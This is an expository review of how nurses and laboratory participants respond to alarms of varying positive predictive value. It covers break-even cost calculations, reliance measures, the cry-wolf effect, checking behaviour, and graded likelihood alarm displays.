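Calling a response misuse or disuse assumes that there is a right amount of use. A simple calculation can supply it. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is true, *F* the cost of a needless response and *M* the cost of missing a real event. More exactly, *M* is the harm that a response would have prevented, minus the cost of responding. Someone who responds can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*F*, and someone who doesn't can expect to lose *pM*. The two are equal when

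*p* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Responding is better whenever *p* is above this break-even point. If a nurse knows only the system's PPV, then *p* is the PPV. The table shows the results for 100 alarms with a PPV of 10%, counting each needless response as a loss of 1.

| Cost of a missed event | Break-even PPV | Cost of answering all 100 | Cost of ignoring all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless response | 50% | 90 | 10 |
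| 9 times as much | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 90 | 190 |

Suppose a nurse correctly believes that 10% of these alarms are true, so she ignores them. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, and she is also acting correctly if a missed event does as much harm as a needless response. But if a missed event does 19 times as much harm, ignoring the alarms is about twice as harmful as answering them. Answering one alarm in ten at random, to match the share that are true (probability matching), would be little better than ignoring them all, with an expected harm of 180 per 100 alarms if a needless response counts as 1.

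Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, object for similar reasons to defining appropriate trust by calibration alone. In their example, a driver's outdated navigation system suggests leaving the motorway when staying on it would be better. The driver may judge the system's abilities correctly and still follow its advice, because they have too little confidence in their own route or a different attitude to risk. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore call trust appropriate when people make the decision justified by the actual prospects with and without the system.

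A nurse can trust alarms far too much and still be right to answer them all. Suppose she thinks 60% of the alarms are true when the real figure is 10%. If a missed event is 19 times as harmful as a needless response, answering every alarm is the better choice whenever more than 5% are true, so correcting her estimate would not improve her decisions. Correcting a colleague who thinks only 3% are true could change what the colleague does, because 3% is below that threshold and 10% is above it.

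A likelihood display is likewise most useful when its grades fall on both sides of the break-even point. If red alarms are true 75% of the time and yellow alarms 6%, a nurse whose break-even point is 50% should answer only the red alarms. If her break-even point is 5%, she should answer both, and the colours only help her decide which to answer first.

The formula also applies when no alarm has sounded. In that case, *p* is the chance that something is wrong anyway, which is 1 − NPV. On the ward with a 2% base rate, that was about 1 in 440. Checking a patient whose alarm is silent would be worthwhile only if missing an event were over 440 times as bad as making a needless check. That is quite possible when the check takes a few seconds and the event could be fatal.

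### Where the formula runs into trouble

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how bad each kind of error is. A needless response may take two minutes of a nurse's time and wake the patient, while a missed event may kill the patient, and there is no agreed unit for comparing them. If one clinician thinks a missed event is five times as bad as a needless response and another thinks it is 19 times as bad, their break-even points are 17% and 5%. At a PPV of 10%, the first should ignore the alarm and the second should answer it. The right ratio also varies between patients, because a missed low-oxygen alarm is more dangerous for someone taking opioids than for someone who isn't.

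The PPV in the formula also has to be the share of alarms that are actionable, not just valid, because the formula depends on the chance that a response will help. If PPV included all valid alarms, using the formula would mean answering nearly all the heart-rate alarms on the children's ward, even though none of them called for action.

Another difficulty is that a nurse can check an alarm before deciding whether to act on it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) deals with the same choice in diagnosis, where a doctor can treat a patient, withhold treatment or do a test first. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

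Checking is a good response to many doubtful alarms, but a poor one when the alarm is probably true and the check is unreliable. Suppose a needless trip to the bedside counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed event as 19 and a glance at the central screen as 0.2. If the glance always gives the right answer, it is the best choice for any alarm with between about a 1% and an 80% chance of being true. An alarm with a 3% chance, for example, is worth a glance but not a trip. If the glance misses one real event in ten, the nurse should go straight to the patient for any alarm with more than about a 28% chance of being true, rather than 80%.

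The formula also covers only one alarm at a time. In the Israeli neonatal unit, treating a baby after every alarm would have taken nearly half of a nurse's time. *F* includes any harm to other patients during a needless response, so it rises as a nurse gets busier. When two alarms sound together and both are above the break-even point, the nurse has to compare how much harm each response is likely to prevent. A 10% chance that a patient has stopped breathing would usually come before a 40% chance of something minor.

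Competing tasks also make it hard to tell too much trust from a sensible use of time. Lee and See describe experiments in which people often missed failures of highly reliable automation while doing several tasks, but detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task. Experienced pilots facing infrequent faults showed the same pattern as less experienced participants. The automation's reliability may have led people to trust it too much, or they may have divided their attention reasonably, given how rarely it failed and how much constant monitoring would interfere with their other tasks. The number of missed failures alone can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure what people gained on their other tasks.

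### A later revision of the trust account

In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) propose moving away from calibration as the main goal. Lee is one of the two creators of the trust model. They argue that research on calibration has neglected how people and increasingly capable machines affect each other, and whether the whole work system cooperates and recovers well from trouble. They want designers to make automation more responsive so that it supports a continuing process of trusting. Their model covers the situation in which people make decisions, the meaning they take from signals, the sequence of interactions and the strategies people use.

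Erin Chiou developed the idea further with a different co-author, Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. The paper defines responsivity as the ability to anticipate what would be useful in varied situations and provide it. For example, a responsive monitor might delay its oxygen alarm while a nurse clears a baby's airway, and sound it sooner if the baby didn't recover as expected. The paper proposes five working criteria for responsivity, including whether a machine takes account of its context and makes clear who is doing which task. It also accepts the criticism that the relational view must be made more concrete before people can design with it or test it.

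This revision is more relevant to designing an alarm system than to responding to one. A nurse with an ordinary oximeter can't make it more responsive mid-shift and still has to decide whether to answer its alarms. But the revision does point to a weakness of the break-even calculation, which takes the alarm system as fixed. If a 10% PPV justifies answering every alarm, then doing so is the best response to a poor system, but the system may still need replacing.

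### How do researchers measure appropriate reliance?

Questionnaires can measure how much people trust a system, but not whether that trust is warranted. Some studies, including *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, ask people whether their trust matches a system's performance. That paper acknowledges that assessing calibration directly would require separate evidence of how well the system performs. Even with that evidence, a measure of calibration would not show how people act.

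*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured what people did with advice from AI systems. Ten of the studies looked only at final decisions, and counted following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. This method counts people who followed wrong advice as over-reliant even if they would have made the same mistake without it.

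Another ten studies used a method from 2023 that avoids this problem. Participants make a decision, see the advice and then decide again. Researchers look only at cases where exactly one of the two, the person's first decision or the advice, was correct:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the first decision was wrong and the advice was correct.
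- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a correct decision ÷ all cases in which the first decision was correct and the advice was wrong.

An invented example shows why both are useful. A doctor makes 200 yes-or-no decisions, 140 of them correctly, and then receives advice that is correct in 160 cases. The doctor and the advice disagree in 60 cases.

| | Cases | What the doctor does | Score |
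|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, advice correct | 40 | Switches in 30 | RAIR 75% |
| Doctor correct, advice wrong | 20 | Keeps the decision in 8 | RSR 40% |

If the doctor leaves the other decisions unchanged, accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, even though the doctor has abandoned a correct decision in 12 of 20 cases. Following the advice every time would have given 80%. Accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies reported, does not show how many correct decisions were abandoned. Neither does the rate of switching, which counts changes for the better and for the worse together. The remaining two studies in the review used a related approach, classifying each outcome by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

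These measures suit some clinical alerts better than others. An order-entry warning appears after a prescriber has chosen a drug, so researchers can compare the first decision with the final one. A nurse in the medicine room usually has no opinion about a patient's oxygen until the alarm sounds, so there is no first decision to compare. The evidence also comes mostly from people without relevant expertise, as 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or online crowd workers. Finally, the measures treat all errors as equally serious unless researchers weight them. A nurse who answers every alarm at a PPV of 10% would appear over-reliant in 90% of cases, even if missed events were so harmful that answering every alarm was the right policy.

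Measures from signal detection theory can account for the consequences of errors. A person who has their own evidence should need less of it to act after an alarm than during silence. Douer and Meyer calculate the best difference between these two thresholds by replacing the base rate in the formula for the best threshold with the PPV after an alarm, or with 1 − NPV during silence. They then compare this difference with how far people actually move their threshold. A person who doesn't move it at all is ignoring the system. They also measure combined sensitivity, or effective *d′*, which is how well the person and system together separate events from non-events.

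In their experiment, 60 students inspected items from an imaginary factory, 40% of which were defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed whether a classifier had classified the item as defective or good. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one, so rejecting an item was the better choice when its probability of being defective was above 40%. The more accurate classifier had a PPV of 82% and an NPV of 91%. After its red light, the best policy was to reject the item unless its length was about seven times more likely for a good item than for a defective one. After its green light, the best policy was to accept the item unless its length was about seven times more likely for a defective item than for a good one.

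| Student's own *d′* | Classifier's *d′* | Best shift in cut-off | Actual shift | Best combined *d′* | Actual combined *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students whose own judgments were less accurate gave the better classifier more weight than the poorer one, but only about half as much as they should have. With the classifier's help, they reached a *d′* of 2.0, but the classifier alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by following the light. A researcher who checked only whether they used the better classifier more would have missed this.

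The method requires many decisions per person, each with a known correct answer. Douer and Meyer used 100 trials with each classifier, half for practice. This is easy to arrange with rectangles on a screen, but on a ward where only a few alarms in a thousand are actionable, a nurse might need months to encounter enough real events.

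## How do people respond to alarms they know to be unreliable?

In a laboratory, researchers can present one person with hundreds of alarms in an hour, set the alarms' positive predictive value (PPV), and know the correct response to each one. Participants in most of these experiments also have other work to do, so answering an alarm takes time away from that work, as it does on a ward.

### Probability matching and its cost

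Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms like those in airliner cockpits. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students used probability matching, responding to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% used an all-or-nothing strategy. According to Manzey and colleagues, these students answered every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were.

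*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) examined how fast people responded to warnings. Manzey and colleagues report that most responses in that experiment were immediate when the warnings' positive predictive value was 39% or more, but slow when it was 25%, the lowest value tested. The cry-wolf effect can therefore make people respond slowly as well as not at all.

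Probability matching is a poor policy for someone who can't tell one alarm from another. If 30 of 100 alarms are true, a person who matches that rate by answering 30 at random will, on average, answer 9 true alarms and 21 false ones, and miss the other 21 true ones.

| Policy | Needless responses | Missed events | Total errors | Cost if a missed event counts 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
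| Ignore all 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Answer 30 at random | 21 | 21 | 42 | 126 |
| Answer all 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Matching is worse than ignoring every alarm if both errors are equally bad, and worse than answering every alarm if a missed event is five times as bad as a needless response. Any other random mixture of answering and ignoring is also worse than one of these extremes, except at the break-even PPV, because each additional alarm the person answers changes the expected harm by the same amount.

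This argument applies only when the person chooses alarms at random. A nurse who answers 30% of alarms may have picked mostly the true ones by looking at the waveform or remembering how the patient was five minutes earlier. A response rate equal to the PPV is therefore evidence of a mistake only if the person had no other information about which alarms were true.

People also match probabilities in experiments without alarms. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, by Ellerby and Tunney, describes a general tendency to spread choices across options that pay off with different probabilities, even when this reduces the total reward. Research suggests that the tendency is instinctive. Many participants also believe they can see a pattern in a random sequence, and those who do are more likely to match. Similarly, someone who wrongly believes that a true alarm is "due" may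 answer some alarms and not others.

### When nobody can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students to test how responses to alarms change with the PPV, and whether being able to check an alarm before acting changes them further. The students ran a simulated chemical plant. In one part of the screen, they ordered chemicals by working out the difference between two numbers. In another, containers of the finished product passed a quality-control station at about six a minute. An automatic detector showed a green light if the product seemed good and a red light with a warning message if it seemed faulty. The student then had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

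The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% throughout. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81%, which gave five groups with positive predictive values (PPVs) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then estimated how often the detector was right. Most estimates were close. The researchers then told the students the true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so any student who ignored alarms knew how many were true.

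Participants gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for either kind of error. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct order, and their points were converted to money at the end. With these payoffs, the break-even PPV is 50%.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way of checking the detector. By the second block of 100 containers, the group with a PPV of 10% answered about 16% of alarms, while the groups with PPVs of 70% and 90% answered nearly all. At PPVs up to 50%, the group averages looked almost exactly like probability matching. The individual results did not:

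| PPV | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some, ignored others | Answered at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored practically all of them, 16 answered some, and three answered practically all. An average response rate can therefore make it look as if everyone answers alarms in proportion to how often they are true, when many people do not.

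Even the students who answered only some alarms tended to answer more than matching would predict. Their average response rates were 20% at a PPV of 10%, 47% at 30%, 66% at 50% and 84% at 70%. The difference at 30% was not statistically significant, but it comes from only five students. If those five chose which alarms to answer at random, they would have made about 49 errors per 100 alarms, compared with 30 if they had ignored them all. Participants in a 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, were similarly reluctant to disregard warnings. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones to the end.

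Manzey and colleagues call ignoring the alarms rational here, because it maximised correct decisions and left more time for the other task. Students with PPVs of 50% or less completed more orders than the rest. Mixing responses didn't lower the alarm scores of the seven students who did so at a PPV of 50%, because every policy is right half the time at that break-even point. The 11 students who answered some or all of the alarms at PPVs of 10% and 30% clearly used a poor strategy. The researchers suggest that these students hesitated to ignore a warning completely and compromised.

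### When people can check

In the second experiment, another 80 students could check the detector. To do so, they opened a menu, chose the container and waited two seconds for a heat image that always showed whether the product was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds in total, during which they couldn't order chemicals.

Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most at a PPV of 50%, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and least at 10% and 90%. They were right about the upper half of the range, where students with a PPV of 90% most often sent the container straight for rework. But students also checked almost every alarm at PPVs of 10% and 30%, even though most checks showed that the alarm was false. Only two of the 32 students in these groups ignored more than half of their alarms, and none ignored 90%. When students had no way to check, 12 of 23 had ignored 90% of their alarms.

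The cry-wolf effect had nearly vanished. As a result, students made better decisions about the less accurate alarms. They were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10% and 95% at 30%, but 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%, because at high PPVs they often skipped the check and acted on false alarms.

They paid for this accuracy with the other task. At PPVs of 50% or less, students completed an average of 60.5 orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues therefore describe the checking at low PPVs as "over-checking". A rough calculation from their figures suggests that this is fair at a PPV of 10% but not at 30%. The lost orders were worth about 21 points per block. At a PPV of 10%, a block contained about 42 alarms, and getting 98% of them right instead of the 90% that students could get by ignoring them all was worth about 13 points. At a PPV of 30%, the same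 comparison gives a gain of nearly 50 points. (The loss of 21 points is an average for the three groups with the lowest PPVs, and the two experiments used different people, so these are only approximate.)

Students were also more willing to risk a needless rework than a missed fault. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 90% often accepted a 10% chance of a needless rework, but those whose alarms had a PPV of 10% would not accept a 10% chance of letting a faulty container through, although the penalty was the same. The story about a chemical plant may have made missed faults seem worse than the points implied. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following an aid than for one made by ignoring it. They cite some early results of their own, but say that the claim needs more research.

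Earlier evidence also suggested that people's responses depend on whether they can check the alarms. In a 2003 review of his own experiments, Bliss found that between 0% and 12% of participants used an all-or-nothing strategy when they could check alarms, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't. Those experiments used PPVs of 50% to 75%, well above most clinical figures, so the results at 10% and 30% are more useful for hospitals.

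### Harder checks and heavier workloads

Students still checked alarms when checking took more effort. In the third experiment, 60 new students had to inspect both temperature and pressure to be sure about a container, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often than the students in the second experiment, and the reduction was similar at every PPV. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

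The fourth experiment added more work. Another 60 students had to order chemicals, judge containers and also exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed sequence, which took at least 40 seconds each time. This changed their behaviour much more than the longer check had:

- **At a PPV of 10%**, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%. The cry-wolf effect had returned even though they could check.
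- **At PPVs of 30% and 50%**, checking was still the most common response.
- **At a PPV of 70%**, students answered most alarms without checking, whereas in the second experiment they had mostly checked.

Bliss and Dunn (2000), cited by Manzey and colleagues, similarly found a stronger cry-wolf effect in busier people. Busy students checked less when the PPV was very low or very high, which saved time for the alarms that were hardest to judge. This is closer to the best strategy when the expected gains and losses are weighed. The danger is that some true alarms go unanswered.

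A more recent experiment shows that people may also start to ignore alarms as they gain experience, even without extra work. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, asked 125 students to act as drone operators, keeping a moving circle on target while an automatic aid warned of people hidden in four surveillance images. They could see only one display at a time, so they had to leave the target to check the images. Schuler did not tell them how accurate the aid was but gave them feedback after each of 100 ten-second trials. The PPV ranged from 18% to 67% across five groups.

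| PPV of 18% | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the alarm | 66% | 59% |
| Followed it without checking | 26% | 6% |
| Ignored it without checking | 8% | 36% |

None of the 25 students in this group ignored 90% or more of the alarms at the start, but six did by the last quarter. The share of alarms that students ignored at a PPV of 33% rose from 5% to 28%. Manzey and colleagues had seen almost nothing like this in their second experiment, in which students also had a way to check alarms and had only one other main task.

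The points students lost by checking probably explain part of the difference. A correct decision about a threat earned at most five points, and students scored about four points less on the tracking task in trials when they checked. At a PPV of 18%, a student who checked instead of ignoring the alarm could expect to gain at most 0.9 points. Schuler calculated that the best policy was never to check, and to follow alarms if the PPV was above 50% and ignore them if it was below. The four-point figure is a comparison of averages, so it could be too high if the weaker trackers checked more often. But even if checking lowered the tracking score by only about two points, it would have lost students more points than it gained them at a PPV of 18%, and most were still doing it at the end.

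The chance to check an alarm doesn't always prevent the cry-wolf effect. It still largely did so in the plant simulation when a check took longer, but not when students were busier or when checking used up most of what they could gain.

### Do false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance?

Meyer's account predicts that a lower threshold will make users comply less but rely more, because false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. If so, a nurse who has come to doubt the oximeter's alarms should still trust it when it is silent. If false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, the nurse will be slow to answer alarms and will also keep checking patients when no alarm has sounded, so the low threshold will save less of the nurse's time.

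Schuler describes two simulated flying experiments that had different results. In one, from 2006, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a drone while monitoring its gauges for failures, with an aid that either gave false alarms or missed failures. The two types of error had largely separate effects. Participants monitored the gauges less well when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures, presumably because people who expected misses spent more time watching the gauges themselves.

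In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested one group with an aid that gave false alarms but never missed a failure, and another with an aid that missed failures but never gave a false alarm. Both aids were right 60% of the time. Misses reduced only reliance, as Meyer's account predicts. But false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, even though silence from that aid always meant there was no failure. The false-alarm group also tracked their target less well than people with no aid.

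Rice suggested in 2009 that false alarms have a wider effect than misses because they are more noticeable. A false alarm interrupts people and then turns out to be wrong, while they may never learn of a miss. People who form one general opinion of an aid would then base it mostly on the false alarms. Manzey and colleagues list other studies that support a wider effect, including one Meyer co-wrote.

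Wickens and Colcombe's results are closer to Meyer's original position. When their aircraft-conflict alert became more prone to false alarms, student pilots complied less but did better on their main task, which was analogous to controlling the aircraft. This fits the idea that pilots looked at the traffic display less because they expected the alert to catch most conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe point out that a lower alert threshold can both help and hurt other work, because people can pay less attention to the alerted task while the alert is silent but are interrupted more often. The balance may depend on how frequent the false alarms are. In the 2007 experiment, the alarm sounded in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong, compared with 47% in the pilots' experiment.

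Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, all students with an NPV of 86% or more relied on nearly every green light, whether 10%, 30% or 50% of the red lights were correct. In the second, students relied on green lights most in the group with the largest share of false alarms. A strong effect of false alarms on reliance is therefore unlikely in their task, but a weak one is possible, because the groups with more false alarms also had a higher NPV, which could have hidden a small loss of reliance. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to settle this question.

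Students were very sensitive to misses when they could check. As the NPV fell from 98% to 93%, the chance that a green light was wrong rose from 2% to 7%, and the share of green lights they checked rose from almost none to about 40%. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, the same fall in the NPV raised checking only to about 9%. Busy people may therefore keep relying on the absence of an alarm after it has become less trustworthy.

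False alarms clearly reduce compliance, and at least one careful experiment, from 2007, shows that they can reduce reliance too. We don't know whether this also happens on hospital wards. Ward monitors produce very many false alarms and have few known misses, the same combination that reduced both compliance and reliance in the 2007 experiment.

### Does an aid have to be 70% reliable?

Many papers on automation cite about 70% reliability as the point below which an aid does more harm than good, a figure from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. If the figure referred to positive predictive value (PPV), nearly every clinical alarm would fall below it.

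Wickens and Dixon's 70% figure refers to an aid's overall accuracy, not its positive predictive value. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how they derived it. They took 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people doing the same task without one. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference, with scores of 2 and −2 for a few more extreme results. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

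The analysis by Rein and colleagues used stricter criteria for including comparisons and measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line relating an aid's reliability to its benefit crossed zero at 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid made performance worse, and without them the line would not cross zero. The analysis found no statistically significant relationship between PPV and the benefit of an aid.

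Some of the individual comparisons show how weakly the two measures are related. In the table, an effect above zero means people did better with the aid. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Task | Overall accuracy | PPV | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a display | 75% | 23% | 1.0 and 1.8 |
| Detecting rare signals | 95% | 40% | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Simulated flying, aid with false alarms only | 60% | 56% | −2.2 and −2.4 |
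| Simulated flying, aid with misses only | 60% | 100% | −1.0 and 0.4, neither significant |

One aid gave a large benefit although more than three-quarters of its alarms were false, while another whose alarms were all true gave no clear benefit. The 70% figure therefore can't be applied to a PPV. The tasks differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that a low PPV is harmless.

High overall accuracy is also easy to reach when events are rare. The sepsis model that Tuttle and colleagues tested classified roughly 87% of hospital stays correctly despite its low PPV, but a program that never gave an alert would have classified nearly 97% correctly. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its accuracy was above 65% if they counted every pair of aircraft that came fairly close and for which the software correctly gave no alert,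 but below 65% if they left those pairs out. A hospital could raise a monitor's accuracy just by counting more uneventful minutes.

Schuler pooled results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every ten-point rise in the aid's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about seven percentage points, and the share they checked fell. The two shares were equal at a PPV of about 70%, though the estimate for checking came from only three papers. Schuler takes the closeness of this figure to Wickens and Dixon's 70% as a sign that people check when they should. But this comparison mixes up two measures. Wickens and Dixon's figure is overall accuracy, not PPV, so the similarity is not evidence of good judgment.

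In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), there were 30 forbidden items in every 100 bags. The version of the aid with an overall accuracy of 70% sounded 42 alarms per 100 bags, and only 21 were true, a PPV of 50%. Participants could inspect every X-ray image themselves. With the basic two-state alarm, the combined sensitivity of participant and aid was about 70% higher than that of the aid alone. The groups had only six people each, but the result again suggests that such alarms can be useful to someone who can check them.

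Another reason not to apply the 70% figure to wards is that Wickens and Dixon included only tasks in which people had all the raw information and could do the job without the aid. Nobody can watch every patient on a ward all night, so a monitor could be worth having there even if it were too inaccurate to help someone already watching the screen.

### How students differ from nurses

The students in these experiments faced a simpler problem than nurses do, and some of the differences affect the results in predictable ways.

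Manzey and colleagues penalised both errors equally, so ignoring alarms with a PPV of 10% earned the most points when participants couldn't check them. If the penalty for missed events had been high enough, answering them would have scored higher. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many people would ignore alarms when lives are at stake. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding orders to answer every alarm where misses are very serious and nobody can check. Airline crews already follow such orders for collision warnings.

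Students also responded with a click, so acting on an alarm took little effort. The researchers say this may have led them to overestimate how readily people act on accurate alarms without checking. The heat image in the experiment was always right, but a nurse may have to walk to another room to check an alarm, and one look may not show whether the alarm is correct.

Events were also far more frequent in the laboratory. At a PPV of 10%, a student had a true alarm about every three or four minutes. On the children's ward in the larger study by Bonafide's group, only 0.4% of alarms were actionable. The experiments described here all used a PPV of 10% or higher, so they don't show whether people would keep checking when 99 alarms in 100 need no action. The students also received feedback, either in practice just beforehand or throughout the experiment, whereas a nurse often never learns whether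 an unanswered alarm was true.

The fourth experiment by Manzey and colleagues is probably the closest to work on a ward, because the students had several tasks at once and could check an alarm only by neglecting another task. They ignored most alarms at the lowest PPV. But the students couldn't tell whether one red light deserved more attention than another until they opened the heat image, whereas nurses usually know something about the patient before they decide whether to go.

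## Do alarms that grade likelihood lead to better decisions?

The students in those experiments had no reason to treat one red light differently from another until they checked, but a likelihood display provides one. Most research on such displays has used simulated cockpits and control rooms to compare binary alarms with alarms that had a yellow warning grade, a red alarm grade and sometimes more. People usually made fewer needless responses with the graded alarms, but whether they also missed fewer events depended largely on where the designers had set the thresholds.

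### How a second threshold makes grades

A graded alarm needs no extra data about the patient. It uses the same reading or score as a binary alarm but compares it with two or more thresholds instead of one. The detector in the earlier worked example had a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate at its middle threshold, and a 59% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate at its conservative one. Suppose the hospital uses both thresholds on the ward with a 2% base rate. Cases above the higher threshold set off a red alarm, and cases between the two set off a yellow one.

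| 10,000 cases, 200 events | True | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 119 | 98 | 55% |
| Yellow | 61 | 882 | 6% |
| All alarms | 180 | 980 | 16% |

If *h*₁ and *f*₁ are the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the lower threshold, *h*₂ and *f*₂ are those at the higher one, and *b* is the base rate, then

PPV of the yellow grade = *b*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) ÷ [*b*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) + (1 − *b*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂)].

The second threshold only sorts the alarms into two colours. It does not change the number of alarms or the number of events that trigger no alarm, so a nurse who responds to both colours in the same way gains nothing from it.

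A designer can also add a threshold below the first one, so that some cases that previously triggered no alert would trigger a low-grade one. With the liberal setting as a third threshold, this new lowest grade would include 18 of the 20 events that the detector missed, but also about 3,000 cases without an event, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be true.

### When most true alarms are red

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms of this kind in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). In their experiment, as O'Brien and Feldman describe it in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, people read digital gauges and decided whether a system was working normally, with or without advice from an automated expert. The advice used either two messages (normal or malfunction) or four (each of these marked as certain or possible). People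 decided more accurately with the advice, and there were some indications that four messages helped more than two. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded advice helped when a second task, tracking a target, was hard, and it did not affect the tracking.

The experiment had only four participants. The automated expert was also more accurate than the gauges, so O'Brien and Feldman could not tell whether people had combined the two sources or followed only the better one.

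Larger experiments followed. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, had 30 students fly a simulated aircraft for two half-hour sessions while engine alarms sounded on a screen to one side. To answer an alarm, a student pressed a key, read the oil temperature and pressure, and then either reset the engine or cancelled. In one session, every alarm was a yellow "WARNING", and 18 of the 100 alarms were true. In the other session, a second threshold on the same detector turned 16 of the 100 alarms into red "DANGER" signals with a higher tone. Fourteen of the 16 red alarms were true, compared with only four of the 84 yellow ones. The researchers told the students these figures in advance.

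| | Binary alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, all alarms | 54% | 37% |
| Answered, true alarms | 56% | 80% |
| Answered, false alarms | 54% | 27% |

With the binary alarm, students answered true and false alarms about equally often because the two looked and sounded the same. With the graded alarm, they answered fewer alarms overall but missed about four of the 18 real faults instead of eight. The gain was larger in the busy periods at the start and end of each flight.

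The scoring rules make it possible to check whether these were better decisions. A student who opened the readings for a real fault and fixed it earned a net three points, and one who ignored a real fault lost three. Opening the readings for a false alarm earned a net zero, while ignoring it earned one point. An alarm was therefore worth opening the readings for if it had more than a 14% chance of being true. Every binary alarm was just above that threshold. With the graded alarm, red alarms were well above it and yellow ones were below it. The best possible score was therefore 54 points a session with the binary alarm and 110 with the graded one. If students always made the right choice after opening the readings, their response rates would have earned them about 44 and 92. Students came about equally close to the best possible score with both alarms, but that score was about twice as high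 with the graded alarm.

Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, repeated the comparison with 40 students and two chances of an engine fault, 10% and 90%. At 10%, students scored 0.77 for accuracy with graded alarms and 0.51 with binary ones. At 90%, both groups scored 0.50. The measure reflects only how well people tell true alarms from false ones, and at 90% practically everyone answered every alarm. That is sensible when nine in ten alarms are true, but it gives a score of 0.50 with either type of alarm, so the score doesn't mean the graded alarms failed. Grades can help only if they give people a reason to act differently, and clinical alarms, with their low PPVs, are much closer to the 10% condition.

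*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared binary alarms with graded ones. Sixty students ran a process-control task in which two possible faults came up in a fixed order, 40 times. Half of the binary alarms were true. In the graded version, 90% of the top-grade alarms and 10% of the warnings were true. Students scored 0.92 with graded alarms and 0.47 with binary ones at deciding which alarms for the first fault to answer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

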